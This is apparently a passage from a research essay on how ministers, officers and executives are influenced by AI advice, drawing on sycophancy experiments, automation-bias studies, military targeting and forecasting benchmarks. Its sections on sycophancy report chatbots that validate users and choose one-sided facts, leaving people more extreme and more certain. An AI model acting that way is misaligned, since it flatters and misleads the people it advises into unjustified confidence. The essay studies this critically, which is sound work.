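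This result does not rule out an effect of AI advice. It is compatible with the AI having reduced donations by as much as £10 compared with no advice, and the average could hide some people giving more and others giving less. The AI also gave participants little reason to change their donations. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, outside a conversation, it recommended donating the whole £97 in all 20 attempts. When it suggested an amount in conversations, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. The researchers think the model accommodated each user's perspective. People can rate such advice highly and still change their decisions very little, because it stays close to what they already want.

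Naveed and Fain found a similar gap between ratings and influence. They had 200 people discuss topics such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same model. The version told to be accurate got the lowest ratings for respect and satisfaction, and was rated 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the version without special instructions. But participants changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions, in 36 to 39 percent of discussions. The accurate version may have been rated lower because it seemed cold rather than because it disagreed, since the instructions affected both its tone and its willingness to disagree.

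People's stated distrust of AI is also a poor guide to how much it influences them. In research by Lennart Meincke and others that Knowledge at Wharton reports, 72 percent of one group said they would not prefer an AI response to an ethical question. In another group, which saw the answers and knew their sources, 53 percent said so. To find out how much a model influences a cabinet, staff should record ministers' estimates before and after they see its advice, as in a judge-advisor experiment. They would learn much less by asking ministers whether they trust the model.

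### Sycophancy and certainty

Sycophantic advice may make a leader surer of a decision without changing it. The largest test, *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), comprised three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models. As Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* explains, participants first gave their opinion on an issue such as gun control and rated how certain they were, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to different chatbots. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's views more extreme and more certain, while a disagreeable chatbot had the opposite effect. People preferred the sycophantic chatbots and considered them unbiased, but thought the disagreeable ones were highly biased.

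Rathje and colleagues found that the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts made people more certain, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable but did not increase certainty. A developer could therefore remove a model's compliments without removing the more dangerous part of its sycophancy. To a minister, the advice might even seem more objective without the compliments.

Opinions about gun control have no correct answer, so these experiments can't show whether the added certainty was justified. Batista and Griffiths tested their mathematical argument about sycophancy on a puzzle that has one. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule that they had to guess. The rule was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated how likely they were to be right. Between rounds, a chatbot running GPT-5.1 gave them another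 sequence that fitted the true rule.

Someone who guesses "numbers that go up by two" learns nothing from 8, 10, 12, because that sequence fits both the guess and the true rule. A sequence such as 2, 8, 14 would show that the guess is wrong. The chatbot's examples always fit the true rule. When it had no instructions about which sequences to choose, only 6 percent of participants found the rule, and average confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. When the sequences came from a random list of even numbers, 30 percent found it, and average confidence fell by 57 points. Instructing the chatbot to confirm people's guesses produced about the same results as giving it no instructions.

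The puzzle is abstract and nothing depended on the answer, whereas a minister has firm prior views and a staff who may contradict her. Still, if she suspects that the adversary is bluffing, a random sample of similar crises would test her theory better than examples a model chose for her. Her staff could draw that sample without telling the model what she thinks.

Even a single number can create false confidence. Suppose the minister estimates that the port will hold out for 30 days, with her usual spread of 10, and the AI model also estimates 30. If the model is as accurate as she is and reached its figure independently, their agreement reduces the spread to about 7 days, and she can be 95 percent sure that the true figure is within 14 days of her estimate. If the model repeated her figure, the spread is still 10, and the true figure will be within those 14 days only about 83 percent of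 the time. If she asks three more times and counts each repetition as a new opinion, she will narrow the range to just under 9 days on either side of her estimate, which will contain the true figure about 62 percent of the time.

Her estimate stays at 30 days, so it is no more accurate than before, and weight of advice cannot measure the change in her confidence. To detect the model's influence, researchers would have to ask how sure she was before and after she saw its answer. To tell whether her new confidence was justified, they would also need to know whether the model was given her estimate before it answered.

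## Experiments with officers, officials and executives

Most participants in the experiments so far were students or online volunteers. A smaller set recruited people more like a minister and her staff, including national security officials, officer cadets, serving military personnel and business executives. The officials and soldiers tended to resist advice, while the executives seem to have trusted a chatbot too much.

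Real accidents have also involved both rejecting correct automated advice and following wrong advice. In 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. In 2003, two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these partly to an error in an automated decision aid and partly to an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Psychologists call it automation bias when people follow wrong automated advice or miss a problem because the system raised no alert.

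### National security professionals

The fourth experiment in Logg and colleagues' work on algorithm appreciation compared 70 US national security professionals with 301 online volunteers. Most of the professionals worked for the US government as employees or contractors. Everyone estimated a man's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events:

- Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016.
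- A North American country, the EU or an EU member would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016.
- Britain would formally start the process of leaving the EU before July 2017.

Participants then saw a number labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people, and answered again. For the three forecasts, the "other people" were entrants in a forecasting tournament.

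The volunteers gave the advice more weight when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either the algorithm or the human forecasters, less than the 0.3 that Logg and colleagues treat as typical, so their resistance wasn't specific to algorithms. The same paper cites an experiment in which experienced attorneys gave advice less weight than law students did when estimating verdicts.

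There is little sign that the professionals knew more than the volunteers, so superior knowledge does not seem to justify their discounting. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice came from people, and the volunteers were more accurate when it came from the algorithm. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals' resistance made them less accurate.

That conclusion rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong about one of them. It put the chance of the sanctions at 12 percent, and they came on December 29, 2016. On the Brier scale, which runs from 0 (best) to 2, the advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on the sanctions, an average of 0.68. Answering 50 percent always scores 0.5, so a participant who adopted every forecast would have done worse than one who answered 50 percent three times. If the sanctions had come a few days later,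 the same advice would have averaged 0.18.

The evidence that the professionals gave the advice little weight is therefore stronger than the evidence that doing so caused harm. The two groups also differed in more than expertise, since the professionals were about seven years older on average and 67 of the 70 were men. The advice was a number with no reasons attached, which is very different from what a language model would give a minister today.

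### Identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries that included the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, based on the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised five times with feedback and then identified ten more aircraft, the last five harder than the first five. On most rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. They were told either that the advisor had undergone extensive testing and training or that its testing was still under way.

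Participants changed their answers 23 percent of the time. After advice from the AI, the rate was about 20 percent among people with the least background in AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate background and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak in the middle group as automation bias among people who know just enough about AI to overrate their understanding of it. If they are right, a single briefing could make a minister who knew nothing about AI rely on it more.

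Three things weaken the curve as evidence. A changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, because the researchers chose at random whether each recommendation was right or wrong. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the top end of the curve depends on few people. Participants also came with their own backgrounds in AI, and those who knew more may have differed in other ways.

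It helps to work out what participants should have done. When exactly one of two options is right, a judge has to keep her answer or switch. Let j be the share of such questions she gets right alone and a the share the advisor gets right. If the two options are equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent, then whenever they disagree the odds that the advisor is right are

a(1 − j) / j(1 − a)

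A judge who disagrees with an advisor should switch to the advisor's answer if the advisor is right more often than she is. If she is right 77 percent of the time and the advisor 90 percent, the advisor has a 73 percent chance of being right when they disagree. If the advisor is right only 70 percent of the time, that chance falls to 41 percent. The judge therefore needs to know how thoroughly someone has tested the advisor.

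Officer cadets seem to respond to this information. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers about half as often. They switched after 8.5 percent of recommendations from a well-tested advisor and 4.6 percent from one still in testing, but it made almost no difference whether the advisor was an AI or a human (6.5 against 6.1 percent). The young civilians responded to neither. (The paper gives two different overall rates of switching for each group, so the comparisons are safer than the levels.)

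This is encouraging, but the cadets had only the experimenters' word for how much the advisor had been tested. Under either description, its recommendations were right about half the time, no better than guessing between two options. A developer's unsupported assurance would presumably have persuaded the cadets as well as a real test record.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, Kahn and colleagues found that cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9 percent of the time (20 of 516 rounds), compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians (143 of 1,592). These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When only rounds with wrong advice are counted, the estimated rates are 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

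The paper suggests that military education and exposure to AI explain the gap, but neither participants' scores for AI background nor their trust in AI predicted who followed wrong advice. The cadets may have been better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, barely better than guessing. The gap remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also took part three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar.

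The figures for algorithm aversion are less trustworthy. Kahn and colleagues define it as rejecting correct advice and report it in 44.4 percent of the cadets' rounds and 45.1 percent of the civilians'. They conclude that both groups reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But the count apparently includes rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer, leaving no advice to reject. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and a four-in-nine chance of AI advice, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice. The analysis has 516, too many for the researchers to have removed the rounds in which the AI agreed.

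The AI would have been right on about 258 of those rounds. If the cadets did as well as they had during practice, they already had the right answer on about 200 of them, so they could have rejected correct advice on only about 60. The paper counts 229 rejections. Most of these must be cases where a cadet was right, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the same answer. The experiment therefore doesn't show that cadets are averse to algorithms, or that they resist correct advice as much as civilians do.

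Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of the accuracy analysis because, on some of them, the image completely hid one of the three features, so participants could not tell by looking whether the advice was right. The excluded rounds are the most relevant to a minister. The low rate of 3.9 percent describes how cadets treat advice they can check against a picture. In the nine-country study, people changed their answers about 3 percentage points more often on the harder rounds, so the cadets may also have relied on the advice more when they could not check it.

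### Approving strikes

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross rebuilt the interface of a real military AI targeting system and asked participants to make decisions about strikes. Some received intelligence attributed to the AI, and others received intelligence attributed to human officers.

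Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people rather than AI, especially when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. In the second experiment, participants also saw some of the information behind each recommendation. A reader's comment on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes this as three points of source data. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) says that seeing this information eliminated the gap between AI and human intelligence, but the study's abstract reports only reduced aversion. Shereshevsky also warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

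The gap in approval shows that participants treated the two sources differently, but not which treatment was better. An officer who requires more evidence before killing people on an AI system's recommendation may be sensibly allowing for errors she can't detect. The added detail may not have improved anyone's judgment either, since approval doesn't measure accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations led people to follow a larger share of both correct and incorrect AI advice. To test whether explanations help officers tell the two apart, researchers would have to include some mistaken targets and see whether officers reject those more often.

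Other soldiers may ignore the AI entirely. The Australian Army Research Centre has published research that recorded what participants did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force, whereas earlier research had relied on surveys. The researchers question the common assumption that people who work with an AI decision aid will at least consider its data. A person who never looks at the advice gives it zero weight, whatever she thinks of AI, and explaining the advice will not change that.

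These results seem to conflict with accounts of the war in Gaza. *Black Box Warfare* mentions reports that many operators took as little as 20 seconds to approve suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli system that scores people on how likely they are to belong to a militant group. Kahn and colleagues think the initial reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

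Even if the reports were right, they would be compatible with the experiments. Suppose operators approve 95 percent of the targets that human analysts propose and 90 percent of those an AI proposes. By the experiments' measure, these operators are averse to the AI, but they approve nearly everything it recommends. Quick approval of an AI's target also shows little about how the operator would have treated a human analyst's target.

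The volume of recommendations also matters. Shereshevsky compares a traditional process that identifies 100 legitimate targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 90 percent of the human targets but only half of the AI's, they would approve 90 human targets and about 9,000 AI targets a year. An AI model could similarly shape a cabinet's agenda by supplying most of the options, even if ministers discounted each one.

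Speed is also hard to reproduce in an experiment. In the war with Iran, the US military reportedly used its Maven targeting system to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Someone who weighs a few cases in a survey may be much more sceptical than someone who has to get through hundreds in a twelve-hour shift.

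### Executives and a share price

The evidence for over-use comes mainly from business. In *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) describe an experiment with nearly 300 managers and executives. Participants saw a chart of the recent share price of Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, and privately forecast what the price would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the stock in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and everyone forecast again.

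The two groups began with similar forecasts. Çelebi (2025) reports in *AI made executives worse at stock picking* that those who then used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by an average of $5.11, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts were less accurate than their original ones, and the discussion group's were more accurate. ChatGPT users also became more likely to give forecasts with decimals, while the discussion group became less likely to. The researchers treat the use of decimals as a sign of overconfidence.

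Parra-Moyano and colleagues suggest several reasons. ChatGPT had no live market data and may have projected the stock's past rise into the future. Its detailed, confident answers impressed many executives. Executives who talked with their peers heard different views, and nobody wanted to look naive in front of the others by forecasting an extreme price.

The experiment gives good evidence that ChatGPT made these executives more optimistic, because it had many participants and assigned them at random. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker, because all the participants forecast the same stock over the same month, leaving only one outcome to score them against. If the price had ended the month well above everyone's forecasts, the ChatGPT users' forecasts would have become more accurate and the discussion group's less accurate.

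The comparison also mixes the effect of AI with the effect of colleagues, because each group had one or the other and nobody revised a forecast with both or with neither. The experiment therefore can't show how ChatGPT would affect a cabinet whose members discuss its answers. Decimals are also a rough measure of confidence, because an executive who copied a price in dollars and cents from the screen would count as overconfident.

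Executives can be overconfident even without AI advice. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (2024) cites surveys in which executives gave ranges that should have contained the stock market's return 80 percent of the time, but did so only 36 percent of the time. When researchers asked GPT-4 for low, middle and high forecasts for thousands of stocks, its ranges were much better calibrated than the executives'. A model can therefore give a reasonable range when asked, even if its ordinary prose leaves readers too sure, and a minister's staff could easily ask for one.

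A larger experiment found that the effect of a chatbot on professionals depends on the task. More than 750 consultants at Boston Consulting Group worked with or without GPT-4 (Fortune, 2023). Those who used it did 40 percent better at developing and marketing a new product, but 23 percent worse at a business problem that required them to assess performance data and analyse an interview with company executives. Harvard Business School, discussing the study, mentions the risk of trusting polished output too much. A minister would face the same difficulty, because a model's analysis of an adversary's intentions may read as well as its summary of a treaty, even if it is far less reliable.

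### Why officers resisted and executives were persuaded

The four main experiments with professionals differ in almost every way that could matter.

| Study | Participants | Form of the advice | Decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logg and colleagues | 70 US national security professionals | A single figure | Revise an estimate | Gave little weight to people or algorithms |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 officer cadets | "Friendly" or "enemy" | Identify an aircraft | Seldom switched, and followed less wrong advice than civilians |
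| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Intelligence on a target, with or without supporting detail | Approve a strike | Approved less often when the intelligence came from an AI |
| Parra-Moyano and colleagues | Nearly 300 managers and executives | A conversation | Revise a forecast | Became more optimistic and less accurate |

Part of the conflict may come from how the researchers measured reliance. Logg and colleagues measured how far the professionals moved toward the advice, whereas the claim that the executives over-used ChatGPT is based on the accuracy of their forecasts. An average rise of $5.11 would result if ChatGPT's figures were $17 above the executives' own and the executives gave them a weight of 0.3. The executives could therefore have discounted the advice as much as people usually do in laboratory experiments and still have lost accuracy because the advice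 was wrong. Without a record of what ChatGPT told each executive, nobody can say whether they relied on it more than the professionals relied on the algorithm.

The apparent rise in the executives' confidence is harder to explain away, and the form of the advice probably matters. A sceptical official who sees only a figure has nothing to consider except its source. A chatbot gives reasons for its figure and answers objections, so an executive may feel that she has investigated the question. The Israeli experiments fit this account, since resistance to the AI fell when participants saw supporting detail. Zhang's experiment with multiple-choice questions fits it less well, because a written justification made no significant difference to how much people followed a chatbot's advice.

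The action at stake may matter just as much. An executive can revise a hypothetical forecast without consequences, but an officer who approves a strike may kill people and have to answer for it. The officers' reluctance grew with the expected collateral damage, as one would expect if responsibility explains it. A minister faces both kinds of decision. She may refuse to order a blockade on a model's recommendation, yet let the model's forecast raise her estimate of the chance that a blockade would work from 40 percent to 60. That higher estimate could then persuade her to order the blockade while she thinks of the decision as her own.

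People also resist advice more when they trust their own skill. The national security professionals made forecasts for their jobs more often than the volunteers did, and the cadets could usually see the answer for themselves. In the nine-country study, people who did better during practice switched slightly less often. The experiments on power would predict that executives resist advice, but most managers are not professional stock pickers, so their confidence may have been low enough for a chatbot to influence them.

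Except in decisions to kill, the label "AI" seems to matter least of these differences. The national security professionals discounted advice from people and algorithms alike, and the cadets switched at almost the same rate for both. How an official treats a model's advice may therefore depend less on her opinion of AI than on whether the model gives her a number or an argument.

### Tactical tasks and strategic decisions

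Identifying aircraft is a tactical task with a correct answer, and the same officer may perform it hundreds of times. Horowitz and Kahn point out that relatively low-level military personnel do this work, rather than people in the White House. They use this to justify testing the general public, but it also limits what the results can show about a president. West Point cadets are a reasonable sample of future Army leaders, but at 22 they are decades away from commanding an army and may use AI quite differently by then.

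Strategic decisions also don't give officers the practice they need to learn when to trust a system. An army can show its officers a thousand aircraft, tell them which ones the AI misidentified, and let them discover that it fails on a particular tail shape. No comparable set of blockades exists for training a minister. Even if training explains the cadets' resistance to wrong advice, the same training may not be possible for advice about an adversary's intentions.

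The forecasts about sanctions, Britain and Nvidia are closer to a minister's questions, because participants could not look up the answers at the time. But the answers were known within a month to about a year, and unlike a minister's decisions, the forecasts could not change the outcome. Approving a strike is the closest of the experiments' decisions to an act of policy, although it concerns one target and not whether to fight the war.

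In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants where the advice came from. Leaders also receive much of their advice through other people, and in government they can't assume they will be told its source. The NZ Herald reports that Israeli officers had long worried that machine learning concealed flaws in their intelligence, and that reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence was derived. A minister who doesn't know that an analyst's advice came from an AI can't be averse to it for that reason, and will give it whatever weight she gives the analyst.

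Hidden AI use can also make a minister too confident. If two ministries took their estimates from the same AI model, their agreement would be no stronger evidence than the model repeating its own figure. A minister who didn't know they shared a source would have no reason to discount either estimate.

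## Surveys, interviews and records of use

In an experiment, the researcher makes sure that the participant sees the advice, but a minister may never see a good forecast, or may consult a chatbot that no official chose for her. Surveys, interviews and public records help show whether leaders use such advice at all and what they use it for.

### Officers' trust in military AI

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers attending the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Most were between 36 and 55. The armed forces draw their generals and admirals from this group of officers, so they are much closer to strategic decisions than West Point cadets are.

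The survey was a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge options whose features vary at random. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the US Army uses in a large war against an equally strong adversary, and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. A computer set the levels of nine features at random for each description. A fully autonomous system was as likely as any other to be described as killing many civilians, so if officers trusted fully autonomous systems less on average, their autonomy was the reason.

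Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one point on the original scale equals 0.25. The table shows how much average trust changed with each feature.

| Feature | Change | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | From the fewest (0–2) to the most | −0.31 |
| Precision | From moderate to maximum | +0.11 |
| Autonomy | From control shared with a human to full autonomy | −0.09 |
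| Regulation | From none to international | +0.09 |
| Purpose | From strikes to intelligence collection | +0.07 |
| Purpose | From strikes to protection | +0.05 (weak evidence) |
| Contribution to the mission | From medium to high | +0.05 |
| Soldiers saved | From the fewest (0–2) to slightly more | +0.04 (could be chance) |
| Platform | Ground, air or space | No clear effect |
| Other countries using it | Adversaries, allies or partners | No clear effect |

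The officers did not simply want less AI. They trusted systems with shared control more than systems that a human operated manually.

Lushenko presents these as findings about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers were rating a technology in use on a battlefield, and they knew how many people it had killed or saved. A minister reading a forecast of an adversary's intentions can't see the forecast's consequences in advance and may never learn how precise the model is. She is left to judge it by its purpose, its regulation and the degree of human control, and an AI advisor can do well on all three without being accurate. If the effects add up, moving from unregulated strikes to internationally regulated intelligence work raises trust by 0.16, more than the 0.11 gained by raising precision from moderate to maximum. These results are about weapons and may not hold for advice, and regulation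 might include useful testing. Still, officers could trust an AI advisor for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy.

The ratings also can't be converted into a weight of advice, because the officers never made an estimate or received one from a machine. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is," but also accepted that AI was a big part of the future. Such an officer might ignore a model's forecast or move halfway toward it. In the chatbot experiments, trust ratings poorly predicted how far people followed the advice.

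### Practitioners' worries about AI

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer survey of more than 100 national security practitioners. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published it in September 2026 with support from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. According to the foreword, most respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they would personally accept. They also leaned toward caution over speed in developing AI.

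This caution is weak evidence of how they would treat a particular piece of advice. An official can fear that humans will lose control of AI and still find a model's argument for a blockade convincing.

The respondents agreed that the US government lacks a dedicated, independent capacity to test AI systems. If they are right, a minister who relied more on well-tested advisors, as the West Point cadets did, would often have only the developer's account of the testing.

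### The forecasts that US intelligence left unused

US intelligence agencies have had a statistical advisor with a good record, but they hardly used it. In 2010 they opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded contracts on world events for points. A price of 0.60 for a contract that pays one point if North Korea tests a nuclear weapon implies about a 60 percent chance of a test. About 4,300 people made some 190,000 forecasts, which proved more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. A separate project from 2010 to 2015 collected probabilities directly from members of the public, gave more weight to the most skilled forecasters, and produced forecasts that were more accurate still.

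For *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022) interviewed 25 national security professionals about what went wrong. One estimated that only 10 to 20 finished intelligence reports ever cited the market. None of the interviewees knew of any attempt to include the other project's forecasts in a finished report. Funding for the market ran out in 2020.

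Fifteen of the 25 pointed to bureaucratic politics. No office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports. The National Intelligence Council took charge of the market but returned it to the agency that had developed it, and that agency believed that running a finished system was outside its mandate. The market also gave junior and senior analysts' views equal weight, and numerical forecasts would have left a record of who had been wrong.

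Fourteen (56 percent) cited a lack of interest among decision-makers. One argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20 percent or 40. That is true of some choices but not others. Suppose the minister thinks a successful blockade would do twice as much good as a failed one would do harm. She should then order it if the chance of success is above one in three, so she should order it at 40 percent but not at 20.

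Twelve people (48 percent) said that analysts and officials did not appreciate how accurate the forecasts were. One analyst "truly did not know it was valuable at all". Only two people mentioned difficulty of use, and only two mentioned opaque methods.

These percentages are rough. Samotin and colleagues took them from answers to a question about how to turn new forecasting projects into permanent programmes, which was likely to lead people to talk about bureaucracy. They counted an answer toward an explanation if any of the three researchers saw a connection. Many interviewees also had earlier ties to forecasting projects, so they may have been more sympathetic to the market than their colleagues were.

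Leaders may not accept a forecast without an explanation, even though few people complained about opaque methods. When Samotin and colleagues asked what should accompany a crowd forecast in a report, most people wanted an explanation of the method. Others asked who the forecasters were or how accurate they had been before. A language model can give reasons immediately, which may make it more popular than the market was, but explanations can lead people to follow wrong advice.

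This is the best documented case of a government setting aside a good statistical advisor. Egocentric discounting explains little of it, because most leaders never saw the forecasts and so could not underweight them. The interviewees' favourite remedy was a senior "champion" who would ask for the forecasts and pay for them. One thought that a few stories about accurate predictions that had changed important decisions would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy. He may be right about what persuades analysts, but a few successes are weak evidence of skill, and a cabinet office could adopt an AI model on the same weak evidence.

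### The Pentagon's chatbots

Unlike the prediction market, chatbots have a champion in US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who has pushed for AI in the Pentagon's daily work. *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that when the department launched its chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, on December 9, 2025, a pop-up on employees' screens read "I want YOU to use AI". The platform first offered Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, 2026.

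James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said at a conference that 1.7 million of the Defense Department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil by September 22, and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). He said that only about 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when the second Trump administration began. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure two days later. The officials must have been counting differently, since the number of people who have ever used a platform can't be smaller than the number who used it in one week.

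Most of this use appears to be paperwork. The chatbots handle sensitive but unclassified material, and a person at OpenAI familiar with their use described routine work in personnel, logistics and contracting. The title of Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, gives another example. The platform could therefore have a million and a half users even if no general asks it about an adversary's intentions. This may change, because Mazol said the department would also put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks, where the staff who prepare strategic advice could use them with the relevant intelligence.

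The contrast with the prediction market suggests that a government's choice of advisor depends more on sponsorship and convenience than on accuracy. A minister would be wrong to treat a model's popularity among her staff as evidence that its forecasts are good.

### Generals and heads of government

A few senior people have described their own use of AI. In October 2025, Major General William Taylor, acting commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that "Chat and I are really close lately". According to DefenseScoop's *Eighth Army commander eyes generative AI to inform how he leads*, he was asking AI how he makes decisions that affect himself, his organisation and its readiness. He also said his command regularly used AI to predict supply needs, and that he hoped it would help intelligence staff make predictions.

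After the remark made headlines, the Eighth Army's press office said that Taylor used AI tools only to learn and explore, not for personnel, operational or command decisions (The Blaze, *US Army says it is not replacing 'human decision-making' with AI*). Neither the remark nor the statement is a reliable record of how he used AI, because Taylor was speaking casually at a trade conference and the press office had a controversy to contain. Both could be true, since a commander who asks a chatbot how to think about a problem may change his mind and still regard the decision as entirely his own.

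Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson gave a clearer account in an interview published by Dagens Industri on August 3, 2025. Thanh Danh (2025), in *AI in government?*, quotes him as saying that he used AI "quite often", if only for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done and whether the government should "think the complete opposite". This is better than asking a model to confirm a plan, although asking about the opposite still reveals his view to a sycophantic model. His spokesman said the AI served "more as a ballpark", according to a Guardian report excerpted in Slashdot's *Swedish PM Under Fire For Using AI In Role*. Even a rough figure can have some influence, since the students in Schultze and Chen's experiment moved slightly toward numbers they knew were random.

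Leaders sometimes use AI publicly without getting advice from it. In May 2023, Danish prime minister Mette Frederiksen read parliament a speech that ChatGPT had partly written. RTÉ reported that she did it to draw attention to the technology's potential and risks.

### AI in war planning

Evidence about strategy is thinner than evidence about paperwork or targeting. Lushenko cites reports that US political and military officials have experimented with AI in strategic deliberations. In a sworn statement, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, credited Grok with helping US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the war with Iran, or about one every three minutes (Fields, 2026, *Pentagon AI chief*, The Hill). He also listed functions that support military planning and "red-teaming analysis of adversary positioning", or testing assumptions about how the enemy has placed its forces.

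A minister's questions have more in common with analysing an adversary's positions than with choosing targets. But a list of functions doesn't show that any commander asked Grok for strategic advice or acted on it. Stanley also made the statement to help the government defend an xAI data centre against a pollution lawsuit, so he had a reason to stress how much the military needed Grok.

AI may also influence nuclear launch decisions without anyone asking it for advice. In their foreword to the practitioner survey, retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that US policy keeps AI out of these decisions, even as the military builds it into the systems that detect attacks, issue warnings and support decisions. A president could therefore follow the policy and still base a launch decision on a warning that AI helped produce.

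### The missing first estimate

None of these public accounts includes what the leader thought before consulting the AI, so nobody can calculate a weight of advice from them. Suppose a government's files contain a model's estimate of a 70 percent chance that an adversary would back down, and the minister's final estimate of 49 percent. If she had started at 40, she gave the advice a weight of 0.3. If she had started at 49, she ignored it, and if she had started at 60, she moved away from it (a weight of −1.1). Kristersson's phrase "second opinion" implies that he already had a first one, but the interview doesn't include what it was or whether it changed.

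Saving every prompt and answer would not solve the problem, because a leader may type her question without saying what she believes. If her staff asked for her estimate beforehand, she might well object because a record of her numerical estimates would also show her mistakes. Analysts may have avoided the prediction market for the same reason.

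## Tests of AI strategic advice, with and without known answers

How much weight a minister should give an AI model's advice depends on how accurate the model is, so even a full record of her beliefs before and after consulting it would not show whether she weighted it correctly. Researchers can measure accuracy directly on questions whose answers become known. Most strategic advice can never be scored this way, so other tests record how models behave in simulated crises, and a few methods look for signs of a bad advisor without needing the answer.

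### Forecasts that resolve

The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who proved unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives the ForecastBench index scores, and the last column shows them converted to Brier scores.

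| Forecaster | Index (100 is perfect) | Brier score (0 to 1, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical superforecaster | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models with no special tuning | Just over 61 | About 0.15 |
| Always answering 50 percent | 50 | 0.25 |

These scores give a rough guide to weighting, because the more accurate of two sources deserves more than half the weight. On questions like these, a minister who forecasts as well as an ordinary person should move more than halfway toward the forecast of one of the best AI systems. That is further than people typically move toward advice in laboratory experiments (0.39). If she uses an ordinary chatbot, she should move less than halfway. This difference may not last, because Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that general-purpose models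 are only about six months behind the specialised systems.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* acknowledges that the comparison is weakened because the superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later. The Institute adjusts for difficulty, but the adjustment becomes less reliable every month.

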